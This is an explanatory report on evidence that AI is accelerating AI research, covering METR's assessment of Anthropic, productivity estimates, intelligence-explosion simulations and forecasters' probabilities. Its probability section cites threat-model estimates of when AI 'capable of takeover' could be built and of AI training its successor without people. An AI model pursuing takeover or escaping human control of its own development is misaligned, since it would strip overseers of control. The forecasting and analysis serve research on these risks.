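An estimate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at its earlier pace, while 1.1 means it hardly sped up, so the choice of analysis matters more than the confidence interval suggests. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, 1.9 is too high.

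METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. Under the main estimate, this would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

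### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most useful evidence on the software-only hypothesis because they separate the effect of better software from that of extra compute. It also included details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

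Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR's account of what caused it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies let it use their models for free. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

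*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Part of the rise could come from a single large model. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a model family above Anthropic's Opus models, scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier AECI trend. Anthropic put that trend at 13.6 points a year, so the jump equals about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above the earlier trend. Based only on such public models, one could argue that Anthropic made one big step and then continued at its old pace.

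The unreleased models make that harder to believe. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller than the headline figure.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic expanded its reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them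 with OpenAI's speed-up.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance helped start the acceleration, but it conflicts with METR's judgement that AI now accounts for most of it. The evidence that could settle this disagreement is redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the new pace might last only as long as reasoning training keeps producing large gains.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of it.

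The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress. METR notes that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) similarly concludes from METR's tests of public models that their research-related abilities are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

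### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's work and counts automatically generated files as not written by Claude.

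Anthropic also counts code output, since the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Human review of the extra code has also become a bottleneck.

The staff survey behind the fourfold productivity figure covered 130 members of Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including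 meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that the model was that useful.

Staff can honestly report large time savings that are worth much less to the company. METR (2026) explains, in discussing its own survey, that people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Saving time on those tasks adds little to the research.

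Anthropic's data on success rates come closer to measuring how much work Claude can take over. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. Its research judgement was less impressive when the comparison was harder. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64% of the time at moments when the researcher had not chosen well, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

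Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish three things: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the first measure and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. This projection assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as steadily as it took over the first part, but the remaining work includes the judgement calls that Claude is worst at.

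The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models has risen a hundredfold. This shows how heavily the company relies on AI labour, but not how much faster its research goes as a result.

Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring results. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Loss falls over time in both, but either better software or more compute can lower it, and a plot of loss against time does not separate their effects.

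### From code to research progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out how much an eightfold rise in code output should speed up research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. In the simplest model, research output is:

Y = C^0.5 × N^0.5

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and Y is the research per person. If AI raises C eightfold and N stays the same, Y rises only by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, because AI has multiplied only one of the two inputs.

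The result does not depend much on how easily code can replace other work. If code were a poor replacement, researchers would spend the time they saved on other tasks, and AI would have to speed up coding even more for code output to rise eightfold. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, the strictest kind of bottleneck, provided the new code is as valuable as the old.

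That proviso is the weakest part of the argument. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, those who had done tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the research gain to about 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought half of the remaining code might also have very little value. If AI code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of it nearly worthless, the gain would be about 1.6. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, which could be too low because it assumes that AI helps only with code.

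Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. With no extra compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes the same kind of calculation in the opposite direction. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from a doubling of overall progress and asks how much AI must be helping researchers. Overall progress comes from better software and from growing training compute. If only software progress sped up, its pace must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times the old one. For example, if training compute grows fivefold a year and software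 efficiency originally grew tenfold a year, software progress must now be 2.7 times as fast as before.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, which means researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of the gain in software progress. This gives a productivity gain of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the faster progress is due to AI. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the pace. She therefore puts the current productivity gain at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

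The match with the staff's own figure is weak support, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra's result also depends heavily on its starting value. With METR's estimate of 1.4 instead of 2 and the same growth rates, software would have to improve only 1.7 times as fast as before. Squaring that gives a productivity gain of 2.8 before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find, the same as Kwa's estimate from code output in the spring.

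### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

These estimates matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its safety measures and includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI and not to extra compute or other inputs.

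In May, METR (2026) had already found that the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report for relying on a small staff survey and for neglecting the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

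METR also read a private version of that report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company considered this more likely to be too high than too low but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

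In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", which the policy allows because either observed or expected acceleration is enough.

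Anthropic now accepts that the threshold applies, but it and its critics still disagree about whether progress has doubled. Some of the uncertainty comes from the comparison period. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. METR's multiple is too high for this purpose if Anthropic had once sustained a faster pace than that average, and too low if AI was already speeding up research by mid-2025.

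### What a company would have to hold fixed

A doubling caused mostly by AI would confirm that better models speed up research, which is one link in the loop. It would not show that the loop could run on software alone, because Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing at its usual rate. Under the growth rates used above, if Anthropic stopped adding chips and software kept improving at its new pace, overall progress would fall from twice the earlier pace to about 1.6 times.

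Software progress would probably slow down too, because researchers could no longer run more or larger experiments each year. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI raises research productivity by 9% per index point, below the 15% a self-sustaining loop would need, which also suggests a slowdown.

To demonstrate a software-only loop, a company would have to fix its stock of chips, including those that run AI researchers, and stop increasing its research staff. It would also need to limit the data it buys from outside, since contractors who write training tasks are human labour too. It would then have each improved model do research on the next one, and record how much compute it took to reach the same level of capability each time. The loop would be self-sustaining if that amount kept halving at ever shorter intervals.

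In the growth model's fully automated example, the first three doublings of software quality take a total of 10.5 months with an r of 1.39 and 21.6 months with an r of 0.70. A company could therefore tell the two cases apart within about a year, if it had already automated the research and could measure software progress accurately enough.

A leading company could test for software-only acceleration by giving one division a fixed number of chips and people, allowing it to use only models it had improved itself, and measuring whether its progress sped up. No leading company is likely to run the test company-wide, since that would mean not buying chips for a year. However, gains at the division's scale might not carry over to the largest models. More simply, companies could publish the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw, along with yearly figures for research compute and staff.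 Outsiders could then work out how much of the acceleration remained after subtracting the growth in chips and people.

They would also need a longer record. METR's comparison has one break, in October 2025, with a steeper line after it. Either a one-time improvement, such as better reasoning training, or the first year of a strengthening feedback loop would produce that shape, but the line would keep getting steeper only if there were a strengthening loop.

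## Simulations of how large and how long an explosion would be

Even if software improvements alone accelerated AI progress, the explosion could be small. Its size depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research, how long it stays fast, and how much the software can still improve. The standard growth equation has no upper limit on software quality, so it cannot show how much an explosion would achieve before it faded. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden add a limit and simulate progress on a fixed stock of chips.

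### The model as an algorithm

The simulation needs an initial speed-up, a starting value of r, the number of times software can double before it reaches its limits, and a parameter p. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, a gain of about 23%. Each run goes as follows:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of AI software, which Davidson and Houlden put at three months, by the initial speed-up. The result is the length of the first doubling.
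2. Double software quality and add the time this took to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). This shortens the next doubling if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits.
5. Go back to step 2.

Because r keeps falling, progress eventually slows and never becomes infinite. Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption of a steady decline could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if the remaining gains needed huge experiments, or hold up until software was within a factor of ten of its limits.

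In this model, r and p measure the effect of research labour alone, with compute held constant. It sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so scarce experiment compute slows research but does not cap its pace.

### Where the parameters come from

The simulation draws each parameter at random from a range.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
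| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys and a growth formula |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Computer vision data, heavily adjusted |
| Distance to limits, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

The initial speed-up depends on how much research labour full automation supplies. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Five AI researchers guessed how much this would speed up AI progress. Their average guess was fivefold, which implies a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When the same five estimated each source of the gain separately, their estimates implied a 28-fold speed-up. The growth formula gives about 15-fold, which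 is a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers multiplied by a factor of 5.5 from faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The estimate of r starts from 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for computer vision. Five adjustments follow:

- More efficient training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies. This doubles r to 2.8.
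- Post-training adds further gains, raising it to about 4.
- Experiment compute stops growing, which lowers it to about 3.
- Researchers no longer get larger systems on which to look for new algorithms, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Researchers will have used up more of the possible improvements by 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

The cut from 3 to 1.7 is based on the ratio between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's doubling times for image classifiers. The doubling for capability is based on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which suggested factors of 1.7 and 2.5. The other adjustments are mostly judgement. Together they first nearly triple r and then cut it by 70%, so accepting only the upward adjustments would imply a far larger explosion.

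Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. The simulation adds no evidence on whether this happens, because the figure follows from the range for r. About 58% of values drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6 are above 1.

The median for p is 0.3, which comes from multiplying a λ of 0.6 by labour's share of software progress, assumed to be half. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, which uses a λ of 1.40, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. With Davidson and Houlden's medians, the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first.

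### How far software is from its limits

No algorithm could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist, so there must be some limit to what software can do with a given amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning.

The simulations assume that the first system to fully automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. A common estimate of the computation a human brain does while growing up and learning is 10^24 operations, which would make human learning about 10,000 times as efficient. Both figures are uncertain, so the simulations allow this ratio to range from 100 to 1 million.

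Human learning is not at the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list ways in which an ideal learner could improve on it and guess the gain from each:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data, relative to the size of the brain | 10–100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3–10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3–300 times |
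| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10 times |

The largest item rests on an analogy with language models. The Chinchilla research found that a model should learn from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. If the same rule held for brains, a much smaller network trained for longer could match a brain using about 30,000 times less computation, but the brain may follow a quite different rule.

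Multiplying the low estimates gives about four factors of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. That is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about a tenfold rise in effective compute each year.

They admit that nobody has seen gains on this scale. The largest gain they found in the efficiency of training a model to a fixed capability, in this case matching GPT-2, was about a hundredfold over three years. They call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". This distance also enters the model twice, because they used a value of ten orders of magnitude to calculate how much r would fall by 2030.

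### A run with the median values

A "year of progress" is the amount AI improved in a typical recent year from better software and more compute combined. Forethought assumes that each contributed half. If software doubles every three months, it contributes four doublings a year, so matching a year of overall progress with compute fixed takes eight. Limits 11 years of progress away are therefore 88 doublings away.

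With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table shows how the simulation proceeds from there, with r starting at 1.2 and p at 0.3.

| Years of progress gained | Month reached | r | Days the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 27 |
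| 6 | 26.4 | 0.55 | 79 |

The company gains about 4.4 years of progress in the first year, little of it from acceleration. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at less than 11 times after about five months, and returns to 8 times after nine months. After about two and a half years, it is no faster than it was before automation, and software has covered a little over half the distance to its limits.

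Changing r or the distance to the limits gives very different results. This table shows how many years' worth of progress happen in the first year, with the other parameters unchanged.

| Starting r | Limits 6 years away | Limits 11 years away | Limits 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

When r is 0.6, progress slows long before the limits matter. When r is 2.4, software gets close to its limits within the year wherever they are, so the distance to them largely determines how much progress is made. Making ten years of progress in one year therefore requires both a high r and distant limits, unless the initial speed-up is very large.

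A larger initial speed-up shortens the whole timetable. With r back at 1.2 and the limits 11 years away, a speed-up of 2 gives only 1.1 years of progress in the first year, while a speed-up of 32 gives 6.7.

### The range of outcomes

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. The table shows the share of runs in which a given amount of progress happened in a short period.

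| Progress made | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

AI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 in three years, and from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. Six years of progress would increase effective compute roughly a million-fold. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that such an increase might let a company run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. An initial workforce of 30,000 would become 30 million.

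They think 30 years of progress in one year is impossible without a radically new approach to AI, because it would require 30 tenfold gains. The simulation could also overstate progress if the current approach stopped yielding gains soon after full automation.

Allowing for retraining hardly changes these results. In a version where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. That version also assumes that software starts further from its limits and that the median r is 1.7, and these assumptions probably explain more of the increase than the gradual takeover does.

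A commenter on the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake the model's formality for evidence. They objected that much of the estimated speed-up came from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and saw no justification for the value of p. The criticism is fair for the probabilities, which depend on the ranges Davidson and Houlden chose. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. The model is more useful for working out what someone has to believe to expect a given outcome.

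### The AI Futures Project's faster forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures progress by milestones instead of doublings. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next on a fixed stock of chips. They then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median time with AI |
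|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best AI researchers | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To an AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

All of these systems would also run as many copies and work much faster than people. In the second step, for example, 19 years of human research takes about 0.3 years if the speed-up rises steadily from 25 to 250 times as the work proceeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole sequence was about a year, but they were extremely uncertain. Their 80% interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

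Forethought calculates that its own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this median. The two models differ most in r. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that if ten years' worth of research had produced an AI as good as a typical company researcher, five more would produce one as good as the best, and that this improvement would speed up progress about fivefold. Cumulative research effort would have doubled about 0.6 times and the pace of progress about 2.3 times, giving an r of roughly 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2.

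Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that efficiency data understate the value of new capabilities, and that doubling r to allow for them is not enough. An older algorithm might never reach a new capability, however much compute it had, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They also see far more room for improvement in choosing experiments, to at least a thousand times the level of the best people. Both views rest largely on intuition. Their survey of eight AI researchers suggests that a company's best researchers are far better than its typical ones, but they have to extrapolate from this to abilities beyond those of the best humans.

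Such a fast explosion is less likely in the group's later model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It tests whether better taste alone, without more coding or compute, would make each doubling of AI's speed-up of research take less time than the last. With median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the earlier forecast each took about 30% less time. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the earlier forecast.

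The change came mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based the new estimate on how fast AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other tasks, whereas the estimate in the first forecast was worked out backwards from guessed timescales. But the new model also includes growth in compute, so its forecasts of when superintelligence arrives don't isolate the effect of software.

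In the 2026 revision, the model began to simulate training runs, so that software improvements take time to reach the AI systems doing the research. This made very fast explosions less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the model might still be missing similar delays. One forecaster therefore gave a 25% chance that, because of unknown delays, it would take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. New evidence on research taste suggested faster explosions, and two of the three forecasters assumed that research taste improves faster than the model had previously assumed. All the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

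### Whether millions of researchers could keep up

Both groups assume that each additional researcher helps less than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 30 times as many AI researchers would make progress about 3 times as fast, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 2.8. This agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval is wide and they reached their estimate by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do.

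The assumption also has to hold far beyond a factor of 30. In the median run, software improves about 17-million-fold, measured in equivalent copies, by the time the company has gained three years of progress. At its fastest, software doubles about every five hours in the run with an r of 2.4 and limits 11 years away, and about every 46 minutes with limits 16 years away. A company would have to find, test and deploy enough improvements for each doubling in less time than many experiments take.

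Trammell's argument that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once applies most strongly to these runs. He points out that experiments have "serial depth", since some computations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because just storing every version of a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

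Trammell gives no figure for the limit. If no doubling could take less than a week, for example, the median run would not change, because its fastest doubling takes almost nine days. With an r of 2.4, however, first-year progress would fall from 10.3 years to 6.3 if the limits were 11 years away, and from 14.7 to 6.3 if they were 16 years away. The objection therefore affects estimates of ten or more years of progress in one year much more than estimates of about three to five.

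A fixed minimum may be too strict, because researchers could find better ways to divide up work as they go. Trammell also notes that a company could improve each AI researcher instead of adding more, the approach that the AI Futures Project's later model emphasises. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a forum post about Trammell's work, predicts that future AI systems will share complex internal states directly. That could remove most of the coordination problem, but experiments would still have to run in sequence.

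The post also quotes a proposal from Trammell's full paper for measuring how much of the work has to be sequential. Researchers could test which improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun depend on earlier ones. If all 82 improvements were independent, 82 teams could in principle have found them at the same time. If each worked only because of the one before, extra teams could have sped up the search for each improvement but could not have worked on them all at once.

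## Published probabilities and the disagreements behind them

No company has tested the loop on a fixed stock of chips, so the published probabilities for a software-only intelligence explosion rely heavily on judgement. Four of them are about 60%, but each refers to a different event.

In a forum post from early 2025, Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a developer could build AI powerful enough to take over without first using AI to expand chip production massively. Greenblatt added in a comment that he saw a roughly 50% chance that a software-only singularity is feasible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his figure for 2027 as 30%. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*,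 another forum post, gives about a 60% chance of explosive economic growth.

Others say what they expect without giving a probability. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expect fast progress but no explosion, while Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
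| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Software alone could raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend | AI supplies the research labour | About 50% | Rough growth model and judgement |
| Greenblatt and Mallen, early 2025 | AI capable of takeover is feasible before AI has raised chip production more than tenfold above trend | AI dominates top human experts before 2040 | About 75% | Judgement |
| Greenblatt and Mallen, early 2025 | AI capable of takeover actually arrives that way | Same | About 60% | Judgement |
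| Forethought, 2025 | Software progress accelerates after an initial jump | Full automation, fixed chips | About 60% | Simulation with chosen ranges |
| Forethought, 2025 | Explosion is faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median | Full automation, fixed chips | About 20% | Same simulation |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last | Only research taste improves | 38% of runs | Simulation with chosen ranges |
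| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without people | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more | Public benchmarks |
| *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* | Economic growth well above 10% a year | None | About 60% | Judgement |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Software progress eventually accelerates | Recent trends continue | 49% of runs | Simulation with chosen ranges |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it | Record in mathematics, company data |
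| Naam, September 2026 | The loop sustains itself | At its current strength | Expects it not to | Loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |
| Lambert, March 2026 | AI progress becomes explosive | None | Expects it not to | Experience of training models |

### Why the figures don't compare

Clark estimates the chance of a step that Greenblatt and Forethought assume has already happened. If someone accepted Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 50%, and both meant the same level of automation, multiplying them would give a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could set off an explosion. That calculation also assumes the two are independent, which they probably aren't, because high returns to research would bring automation sooner.

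The event Clark is forecasting also depends on the wording. His newsletter describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the same forecast as a model fully training its successor. A company might have a system that could do this and still keep people in charge of training. Clark also thinks a model might train its successor within a year or two, but is more confident of this for small models than for the most advanced ones. Any of these events could happen without the successor speeding up research. In October, Clark wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that it was "evident" that the early stages of the singularity had begun, a much looser claim that no particular observation could confirm.

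Greenblatt and Mallen's 75% is higher than Greenblatt's 50% because it covers more routes. A developer could also reach the same level of AI through a single large advance, a one-time speed-up from automation, or buying many more of the chips that factories already produce. If a software-only explosion were always enough to reach that level, the other routes would have to work in half of the remaining cases to bring the total to 75%. Greenblatt and Mallen think developers would usually take such a route if one existed, because expanding chip production is slow and difficult. Their estimate for what will actually happen is therefore only 15 points lower, at 60%.

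Even Greenblatt's 50% and Forethought's 60% use different thresholds. Greenblatt counts only an explosion that yields more than five years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, while Forethought counts any acceleration after the initial jump, however soon it fades.

Some prominent warnings don't include a probability. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) summarizes Chan and colleagues' message as a warning that an intelligence explosion could follow once AI research is automated. Someone who put the chance at 10% could agree with that warning, as could someone who put it at 90%.

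### The arithmetic behind Greenblatt's 50%

Greenblatt is one of the few people to show how he reached his figure. He estimated that AI software had been getting 3 to 4 times as efficient each year, while hardware grew about fourfold a year and research labour, adjusted for duplicated effort, about 1.6-fold. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would take about 2.5 times as long to make the same progress, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

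He later marked his original calculation as wrong and pointed readers to a correction. With the corrected method, his inputs give:

r = 0.6 × ln(3.5) / (0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(1.6)) ≈ 0.90

The fraction is the return to increasing labour and compute together. The supply of chips is fixed, so the fraction is multiplied by 0.6 to leave only the part due to labour. Greenblatt also guessed that each doubling of efficiency was equivalent to 1.1 doublings of labour, which raises r to 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. If each was equivalent to two doublings, as Davidson assumes when he adjusts for new capabilities, r would be about 1.8. Greenblatt's 50% probability therefore depends heavily on how much more useful a more capable AI researcher is, which nobody has measured.

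A sceptical reader objected that AI progress had always come from scaling up hardware, software and spending together. Hardware had always grown more slowly than software improved, the reader argued, so past trends already reflected that gap and there was no reason for software to pull ahead now. Under the hypothesis, software could pull ahead because after full automation, better software would also supply research labour. But past trends can't show how much that would help, because people did most of the research during that period.

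### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists his four main arguments:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process.
- Each further gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last.
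- Faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money.
- AI progress had shown no sign of speeding up.

These arguments support one another. AI companies have been adding chips, staff and AI assistance. If all of this only kept progress steady, ideas must be getting harder to find about as fast as companies add these resources, so progress would slow without more chips.

Naam published this in September 2026, before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a version of the case in November. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last.

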